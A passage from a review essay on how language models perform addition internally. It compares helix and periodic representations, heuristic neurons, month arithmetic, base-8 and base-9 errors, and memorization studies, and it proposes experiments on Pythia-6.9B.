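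The periodic features come from pretraining. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch had none of them and reached only 94.44% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's representations of the numbers and learned everything else from scratch. Pretraining on general text evidently taught the model something useful about numbers before it practiced addition, though perhaps less about rare numbers than about common ones.

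### Adding by rotation

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also describe numbers as positions on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, say there is limited evidence that models use this circle. They tried to trace a whole addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with operands from 0 to 99.

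They model the hidden state for a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

The sine and cosine place *a* on a circle for each period, and *a* itself measures distance along a line. A point that moves around a circle while advancing along a line traces a spiral called a helix. The researchers call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

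A model can add numbers in this form by adding their angles, much as turning a clock hand forward by seven hours and then by two moves it nine hours. On each circle, *a* has an angle of 360° × *a* / *T*, ignoring full turns. For 27 + 62:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 62 | Sum | Answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 144° | 288° | Numbers ending in 4 or 9 |
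| 10 | 252° | 72° | 324° | Numbers ending in 9 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 223.2° | 320.4° | 89 and 189 |

On the largest circle, neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 89 into 88 or 90. The period-10 circle corrects this error because it places neighboring numbers 36° apart. The line then distinguishes 89 from 189. The model can follow this procedure without having seen 27 and 62 together, but the periods suit base-10 notation and would give the wrong last digit for many sums in base 9.

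In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the process through the layers:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for possible answers.

This agrees well with the route Stolfo and colleagues had found, and it also describes the inputs and outputs of the late MLPs.

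Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by patching in the helix formula's approximation of an operand's hidden state instead of the real state. At its best layer, the approximation raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real state. A polynomial with the same number of terms recovered 37% of the effect.

The formula did less well on other calculations. When the model multiplied a number by 1.5, the formula recovered 66% of the effect, less than a standard method of compressing the hidden state to the same size did. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the hidden state probably contains structure that the helix misses.

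The least certain part is the rotation itself. To add two angles, a model could use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which requires multiplying features of the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something like this, but they could not find the multiplication in the network. They know which layers receive two helices and which layers output one, but not how the neurons between them combine the numbers.

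### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The models discussed so far are small and openly available. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, by tracing how its internal features affect one another.

In their account, the model adds along two parallel paths, one for approximate size and one for finer detail. For 36 + 59, the first could narrow the answer to somewhere in the nineties while the second determines that it ends in 5. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, where low-frequency features approximate the size and high-frequency ones determine the remainder.

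The path for the last digit also contains features that behave like entries in a table. An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one that responds to operands ending in 6 and 9 and favors answers ending in 5. The same feature works for 36 + 59, 136 + 29 and any other sum with those final digits. So a model that had memorized an entry for every pair of digits could still calculate sums it had never seen.

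Researchers could test whether a neuron is part of a rotation or a lookup table. On a period-10 circle, 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and 5 + 0 all end at the same angle, so a neuron that depends only on that angle would respond to all three, while one that acts as a table entry for 6 and 9 would respond only to that pair.

### Counting months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its addition mechanism for anything besides written sums, with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle with twelve positions and could have moved six places around that circle.

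The evidence comes from patching the model's internal state from one kind of question into the other. When the researchers inserted the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, the second procedure produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month.

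The extra 100 makes sense if the model relies on circles. Feucht and colleagues found features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because sums of months are always small.

The experiment also showed where some of the model's mistakes occur. Llama-3.1-8B answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. Patching revealed the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of the month questions that the model got wrong. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, such as 30 to June.

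*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar weakness over a wider range. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of them overall when sums went up to 96. Fine-tuning the model on month questions sharpened its existing features with periods of 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12.

Much of the addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons fall into groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a different period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the research company behind much of the study, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The period-2 group gets 0, and the period-5 and period-10 groups both get 4. Combining these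 results with those from the larger circles gives 14.

Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles, but only after making the features ten times as strong as normal. They take this to mean that the circles alone may not fully override later processing. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Whether these accounts contradict one another

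The heuristic and periodic accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires for results ending in 8 follows a digit rule and also has a period of 10. A rule that covers results from 150 to 180 resembles one peak of a wave with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J are periodic in the operands and their sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fit both descriptions, because each has a simple firing pattern and belongs to a group that computes a remainder.

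Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. Some of the neurons they found fit the periodic account poorly. For example, one fires in subtraction when the result is a multiple of 8, which the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't track. The numbers most strongly associated with it, such as 192, 384 and 576, are all multiples of 16. This looks more like a pattern learned from text about computers than a step in a general subtraction method, though no one has traced its origin.

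The more substantial disagreement is about how the computation is organized. If a model adds by rotation, it first builds a representation of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. In the simplest version of the heuristic account, independent neurons raise the scores of particular answers. The month experiments favor an intermediate sum. If the neurons processing "6 + 8 =" had only made the token 14 more likely, transferring their output to a question about months should have produced 14. Llama-3.1-8B answered February instead, so its later layers must have received the sum in a form they could convert. The heuristic account can explain this if some neurons pass information to later layers, but it then looks more like a step-by-step procedure.

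Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the calculation of remainders to attention, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama attribute nearly all the calculation to MLPs. The filtering method might explain part of this conflict. If attention was carrying the operands' remainders to the last position, filtering them out would have disrupted the MLPs' later calculations. But Zhou and colleagues also found that attention's own output favored answers with the correct remainder, so the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL may actually divide the task between attention and MLPs differently than GPT-J and Llama do.

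Different models may do arithmetic differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the sum's helix was less influential in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia. They also note that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it would need some way to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues likewise expect that single-digit tokens could lead to a different mechanism.

### How much remains unexplained

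Each study measured success differently:

| Study | Main model and operands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, 0 to 300 | The selected components keep 96% of the correct answer's normalized score, and 91% of important neurons match a rule |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, 0 to 260 | Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 5.9% without low-frequency components and 27.1% without high-frequency ones |
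| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, 0 to 99 | The helix formula recovers 86% of an operand's effect |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 to 100 for sums | Patching from months to addition gives the predicted number in over 60% of cases |

The 96% shows that the researchers found the components that matter. Those components could still do things that the rules don't describe, so the figure doesn't mean that the rules explain 96% of arithmetic. The 91% is a share of neurons, not of correct answers.

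Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer to testing a complete description. With only the most important 1% of its neurons, GPT-J still solved 80% of the additions it normally gets right. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from their periodic formulas, the model performed about 75% as well. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the formulas reproduce about 60% of GPT-J's correct additions. But they left the rest of each neuron and the network's later processing in place.

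Both the 96% and the 60% also leave out problems the models got wrong, because the researchers tested only prompts the models could already answer. This matters most for GPT-J, which solved 80.5% of additions with operands below 100 and instructions in the prompt, but only 23% with operands up to 300 and no instructions. An explanation based on the problems it solved in the second setting covers fewer than a quarter of the problems in that setting.

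Multiplication is less well understood than addition. In Llama3-8B, multiplication required 20 attention heads, compared with six for addition, and the selected components preserved 90% of the correct answer's normalized score, compared with 97% for addition. The studies of periodic features concentrated on addition, and none traced how a model multiplies 23 by 18. GPT-J had its largest frequency gaps on this kind of problem.

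The mechanism a model uses can also depend on how the problem is written. Stolfo and colleagues found that half of GPT-J's top neurons for sums in numerals were also among the top neurons for sums in number words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends the comparison to symbols, word problems and code, identifying the most important neurons for each form separately and then checking for overlap. Until researchers make similar comparisons across number bases, knowing how a model adds 27 and 62 in base 10 is not enough to tell which neurons it would use for the same digits in base 9.

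## Where the behavioral and internal evidence agree and conflict

Researchers have measured GPT-J's frequency gap and examined its internal values while it adds, so it is a good model for testing whether a frequency gap can come from calculation. Number bases are harder to study this way because the best-known results come from GPT-4, whose internal values are not public.

### The same additions from outside and inside

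| Study | Operation | Operands | Prompt | GPT-J's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues, published version | Addition | 0 to 99 | Two solved examples | 80.6% |
| Razeghi and colleagues, published version | Multiplication | 0 to 99 | Two solved examples | 25.5% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Addition | 0 to 99 | An instruction to output only a number | 80.5% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Addition | 0 to 300 | The sum alone | 23% |
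| Nikankin and colleagues | Multiplication | 0 to 300, with products up to 520 | The product alone | 46% |

The first and third rows cover the same 10,000 addition problems, and GPT-J got almost the same share right in both. The prompts differed, so it may have missed different problems. Still, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe is a reasonable candidate for the process behind the 29.2-point addition gap in the published frequency study.

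GPT-J's 69.2-point gap for multiplication has no matching internal evidence. Nikankin and colleagues kept only multiplications whose products GPT-J represents as one token, which limits the products to about 520. By our count, only a third of the multiplications in the original frequency test have products that small. Findings about addition may not apply to multiplication either, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B were unique to that operation.

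### GPT-J's wrong sums

Only a little more than half of GPT-J's wrong answers to addition problems were numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of these numbers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high, so the last digit was correct in nearly three-quarters of them.

Errors of 10 are more common than errors of 1. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 explain this better than missing stored answers do, because numbers that are 10 apart have the same position on all three circles. A model that had no stored answer for 27 + 62 and recalled a neighboring sum, such as 27 + 61, should miss by 1 at least as often as by 10.

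Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that GPT-J was failing to carry. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They then looked at the final scores and found that GPT-J generally favors smaller answers, which they think explains why it makes more mistakes with large operands.

The preference for small answers could also explain the frequency gap. Large operands are rarer, so a model biased against large answers would do worse on rare operands even if operand frequency had no effect. But the bias could itself come from frequency, since small numbers are more common in text and language models tend to produce common tokens more often. No one has tested whether frequency causes the bias in GPT-J.

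The answers that were not numbers also complicate the comparison. If they are more common with rare operands, part of the gap has nothing to do with addition.

### How partial rules could produce a gap

A model could have a frequency gap without storing any sums if it combined the preference for small answers with the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Suppose that for 27 + 62, the rules give 89 a lead of 2 points over 79, and the preference for smaller answers adds 1.5 points to 79. The model still answers 89. For a rarer pair of operands, suppose the rules fire half as strongly. They now give the right answer a lead of only 1 point, which is less than the 1.5 points from the preference, so the model's answer is 10 too low.

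These numbers are invented, but experiments support parts of the explanation. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules gave the right answer slightly less support on problems the model got wrong. They also found first-layer neurons that respond to particular numbers, including one that fires for numbers near 17 or 170. A model could plausibly learn a better neuron of this kind for a number it sees often.

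Small imprecisions in how a model represents numbers can also cause many wrong answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). Yet adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect the model from such errors. If rare numbers have slightly noisier representations, that protection could fail more often for them.

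Neither study sorted its neurons or representations by how often each number appears in the pretraining text, so it is still a conjecture that GPT-J's rules are weaker, or its helix less precise, for rare operands.

The conjecture fits the published frequency study, in which the gap remained after the researchers removed the problems they considered memorized. In the preprint, Razeghi and colleagues called memorization a plausible explanation. The internal evidence makes that explanation less plausible for addition but does not settle the question for multiplication.

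### A last digit of 9 where base 9 needs 0

If GPT-J used its circles for 27 + 62 in base 9, the period-10 circle would still point to numbers ending in 9, but the correct answer is 100, which ends in 0.

The same problem occurs whenever the right column carries in base 9. If the last digits add up to nine, the circle gives 9 instead of 0. If they add up to more than nine, it gives a digit that is one too low. A model that used only these circles would always give the base-10 sum and score zero on the base-9 test.

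A model cannot correct the base-10 sum afterward using the sum alone. In base 10, 30 + 60 and 28 + 62 both equal 90, but in base 9 the first is 100 and the second is 101, because only the second has a carry in the right column. A model that had kept the total but lost the operands' digits could not reliably give the right answer.

Other periods would not necessarily help with base-9 arithmetic. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues looked for include some based on the remainder after division by 9, but that remainder is calculated from the number as read in base 10. Applied to the base-9 numeral 27, such a rule would give the remainder for twenty-seven, which is 0, instead of the correct remainder, 7.

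### GPT-4's score in base 8

The circles alone would also produce no correct answers in base 8, but GPT-4 got 82.3% right. If GPT-4's addition resembles GPT-J's, it must have had some way of converting from base 10 to base 8.

It might have applied a fixed correction. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, discuss an earlier suggestion that models add in base 8 by adding 22 to the base-10 sum. This works for 57 + 36, where the base-10 sum is 93 and the base-8 answer is 115. Other problems need a different correction:

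| Columns that carry | Correction in base 8 | Share of base-8 test | Correction in base 9 | Share of base-9 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | +2 | 18% | +1 | 19% |
| Left only | +20 | 42% | +10 | 41% |
| Both | +22 | 40% | +11 | 39% |

These are the expected shares among all two-digit problems that pass Wu and colleagues' filter. A single fixed correction could get at most 42% of the base-8 problems right, about half of GPT-4's score, so GPT-4 must have chosen between corrections or used another method. In base 9, always adding 10 would have scored 41%, well above GPT-4's 23.4%.

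GPT-4 may have learned separate rules for base 8 from text about computers, or it may have converted the numbers to base 10 and back. It may also have written out its steps, which the prompt allowed. We can't determine which of these it did from the studies of smaller models. They show that a model can add using mechanisms tied to base 10, but GPT-4 may have had other mechanisms as well.

### Wrong answers that would separate the accounts

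A model's wrong answers could reveal more than its score. For 57 + 36 in base 9, where the correct answer is 104, five mistakes would be especially informative:

| Answer | How a model could reach it | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | Adds in base 10 | A stored base-10 sum or a base-10 computation |
| 94 | Adds in base 10, then corrects only the last digit | A base-10 sum with an incomplete correction |
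| 85 | Converts to 52 + 33 and does not convert the sum back | Conversion through base 10 |
| 84 | Adds the columns in base 9 but forgets the carry | A column procedure that works in base 9 |
| 115 | Carries at eight | A base setting with the wrong value, or a habit from base 8 |

One wrong answer could be a chance error, so the evidence would have to be error counts over hundreds of problems, such as those in GPT-4's released responses. A model that had stored some base-9 sums should answer those sums correctly, and its errors should have no regular connection to the carries.

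### Gemma's base-10 sums in base 8

Ye and colleagues made a similar count for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, after studying a simpler task called off-by-one addition. The prompt contains examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3, and a model that follows the pattern answers 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples.

In Gemma, Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to six attention heads that carry it from the examples to the new question. Each head contributes part of the change. For instance, one raises the score of the number after the ordinary sum, and another raises the scores of all digits above that sum. With sixteen examples, Gemma got 86% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the output of the six heads with their output from ordinary addition, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the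 output of six random heads had little effect.

They then gave Gemma 32 examples of base-8 addition and tested three kinds of problem, with 100 prompts each:

| Change needed to the base-10 sum | Example | Gave the base-10 sum | Correct in base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93% | 93% |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16, from 41 to 43 | 83% | 14% |
| Both digits | 13 + 35, from 48 to 50 | 68% | 16% |

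When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of the same six heads, Gemma gave the base-10 sum on all 300 prompts. This supports the idea that Gemma first adds in base 10 and then sometimes corrects the result. They suggest that Gemma can learn to add 2 but has trouble learning when to. They describe this process as one possible algorithm, and their experiment does not trace every step.

Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so it receives 25 as a 2 and a 5. It could in principle have added the columns in base 8, but it mostly gave the base-10 sum. Receiving separate digits is evidently not enough for a model to use a procedure that works in any base.

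The first row also shows why the filter used by Wu and colleagues matters. Gemma looks competent in base 8 on problems where the base-10 answer is also correct, but its accuracy on the others is about 15%, far below GPT-4's 82.3%. If GPT-4 also corrects base-10 sums, it does so much more reliably.

### Removing weights that the model uses for recitation

Merullo and colleagues studied memorization by removing some of OLMo-2-7B's weights, which reduced its scores on arithmetic-heavy tests to about 70% of their original level. How they chose those weights helps in interpreting the drop.

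Merullo and colleagues measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change in a particular direction, meaning a particular combination of many weights. Changing the weights in a direction that the model uses to recite one passage greatly increases the error on that passage but has little effect on other text. The researchers averaged curvature over about 20 million tokens, so these directions had low average curvature, while directions that the model uses for many kinds of text had higher averages.

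The model's internal activity fits this reasoning. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions. In the layer 22 MLP, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

Stored sums, partial rules or a complete base-10 adder would each explain the damage to arithmetic. Most text contains no sums, so a mechanism that the model uses only for sums would have low average curvature even if it could add any two numbers. Merullo and colleagues likewise suggest that arithmetic depends on specialized directions "regardless of whether those individual datapoints are memorized".

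Measuring curvature on text made up entirely of different sums would be more informative, because an adder used for all of them should then have high curvature, while directions that each store a single sum should still have low curvature.

### Symbols, words and code

The frequency and base tests change the numbers or the rules of a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a study from July 2026, kept both the same and changed only how the problem was written. It gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code, with no solved examples.

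The way a problem was written had a large effect on accuracy. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got 21.0% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. Llama-3-8B scored 75.4%, 65.3% and 96.9% on the same three formats. A model's score on multiplications written in symbols can therefore greatly understate what it can do with the same numbers.

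The researchers identified the most important neurons separately for each format and found a core set that all three shared. Keeping only these neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of Llama-3-8B's performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them made performance fall rapidly. The neurons also tended to follow similar kinds of rule in each format, and for addition, 53.9% had the same classification in all three.

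They next looked at problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not another. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one, the model corrected over 97% of its addition and subtraction errors and 80–85% of its multiplication errors. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that most of these failures came from the state of shared neurons rather than from separate mechanisms. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the neurons in the layers they studied were already raising the score of the right answer, so copying their activity may just have supplied that answer. The overlap between the separately identified sets of neurons is better evidence that the formats share a mechanism.

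A shared mechanism would explain why a model could do worse on an unusual wording without having stored the answers to the usual one. But it doesn't predict success in base 9. Neurons that favor 89 for 27 + 62 help in all three formats because the correct answer is the same, but in base 9 they would favor a wrong answer.

### Why the comparison is loose

The internal studies mostly use open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4's results across bases most need an internal explanation, but GPT-4 is closed and may have mechanisms that those models lack.

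The number ranges also differ. GPT-J's representations change abruptly at 100, so an explanation of its two-digit addition may not apply to operands up to 300. Even when the numbers match, the prompt can affect the results. GPT-J's large frequency gaps appeared only when the prompt contained solved examples, which Nikankin and colleagues left out to isolate the components that do arithmetic.

Most internal studies examine a single-token answer, while the models in the base test could write out their work. We can learn little about written column addition from how a network produces 89 in one step. The internal studies also focus on correct answers, which limits their use here because a frequency gap consists of errors.

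### The evidence against each account

The table compares the main findings with the four accounts of how a model might produce a correct sum:

| Finding | Stored answers | Partial rules | Base-10-specific computation | Base-general procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J does better on frequent operands | Fits | Fits if rules are weaker for rare numbers | Fits if rare or large numbers cause more errors | Fits on the same condition |
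| GPT-J's wrong sums usually miss by 10 | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits | Possible |
| Important neurons in Llama3-8B each respond to many problems | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Possible |
| GPT-4 scores 23.4% in base 9 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts, unless something else makes base 9 unreliable |
| GPT-4 scores 82.3% in base 8 | Requires many stored base-8 sums | Requires rules for base 8 | Requires correction or conversion | Fits |
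| Gemma often gives base-10 sums in base 8 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| OLMo-2 loses arithmetic along with recitation | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Llama-3 shares neurons across symbols, words and code | Fits if storage ignores wording | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The findings come from several models, so a column can't be used to judge any one model. The last two rows don't distinguish between the accounts. Stored answers are hardest to reconcile with the internal evidence, and a base-general procedure is hardest to reconcile with the results in bases 8 and 9. None of the findings clearly separates partial rules from a base-10-specific computation, partly because a large enough set of rules could carry out such a computation.

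### Two experiments on Pythia-6.9B

Researchers could compare the behavioral and internal evidence more closely by running both kinds of test on one model. Pythia-6.9B is a good candidate because its training text is public and researchers have already found both a helix and heuristic neurons in it. It gets 77.2% of two-digit additions right, which leaves enough errors to study.

The first experiment would test whether imprecise representations cause the frequency gap:

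1. Count each number from 0 to 99 in the training text, and search that text for the solved sums.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on all 10,000 additions, and compare common and rare operands of similar size.
3. Fit the helix formula to the common numbers, and use it to predict the internal state for each rare number.
4. Replace the rare numbers' real states with the predicted ones, and measure accuracy again.

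The fourth step is practical because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%. The helix only approximates the states it replaces, so the replacement itself may lower accuracy. Researchers should therefore also replace the states of common numbers, using a helix fitted without them.

Suppose accuracy is 85% for common operands and 65% for rare ones before the replacement, and 80% and 78% afterward. Imprecise representations, rather than stored answers, would then explain most of the gap, because a cleaner representation of 83 can't supply a sum that the model never stored. If the gap stays at 20 points, it must have another cause. Researchers could then check whether accuracy depends on the exact sum appearing in the training text, as it would if the model stored answers, or on how strongly the heuristic neurons fire.

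The second experiment would test what the model reuses when it adds in another base. Pythia-6.9B probably can't add in base 9 from a prompt, so researchers would first fine-tune a copy on sums in bases 8, 9 and 10, naming the base each time. They would hold back half the operand pairs for testing. If the copy succeeded only on pairs it had trained on, it would have stored the answers.

If it also solved new pairs, activation patching could show how. Take 57 + 36 in base 9, where the correct answer is 104. The researchers would insert two different internal states into this problem, one at a time:

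- The first would come from 23 + 45 in base 10, taken where the sum of 68 forms. If the copy adds in base 10 and then applies the correction of 11 that 57 + 36 requires, it should answer 79. This would be a clear sign, because 79 is not a base-9 numeral.
- The second would come from the word that names the base in a base-8 prompt. If the base is a setting in a general procedure, the copy should now carry at eight and answer 115.

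Fine-tuning could create a mechanism that the original model lacked, so a result of 115 would not show that Pythia-6.9B had a base-general procedure all along. The researchers could check for this by disabling the original model's base-10 neurons in the fine-tuned copy. If accuracy fell in both bases, base-9 addition would depend on those neurons, but if it fell only in base 10, the copy would have learned base-9 addition separately.
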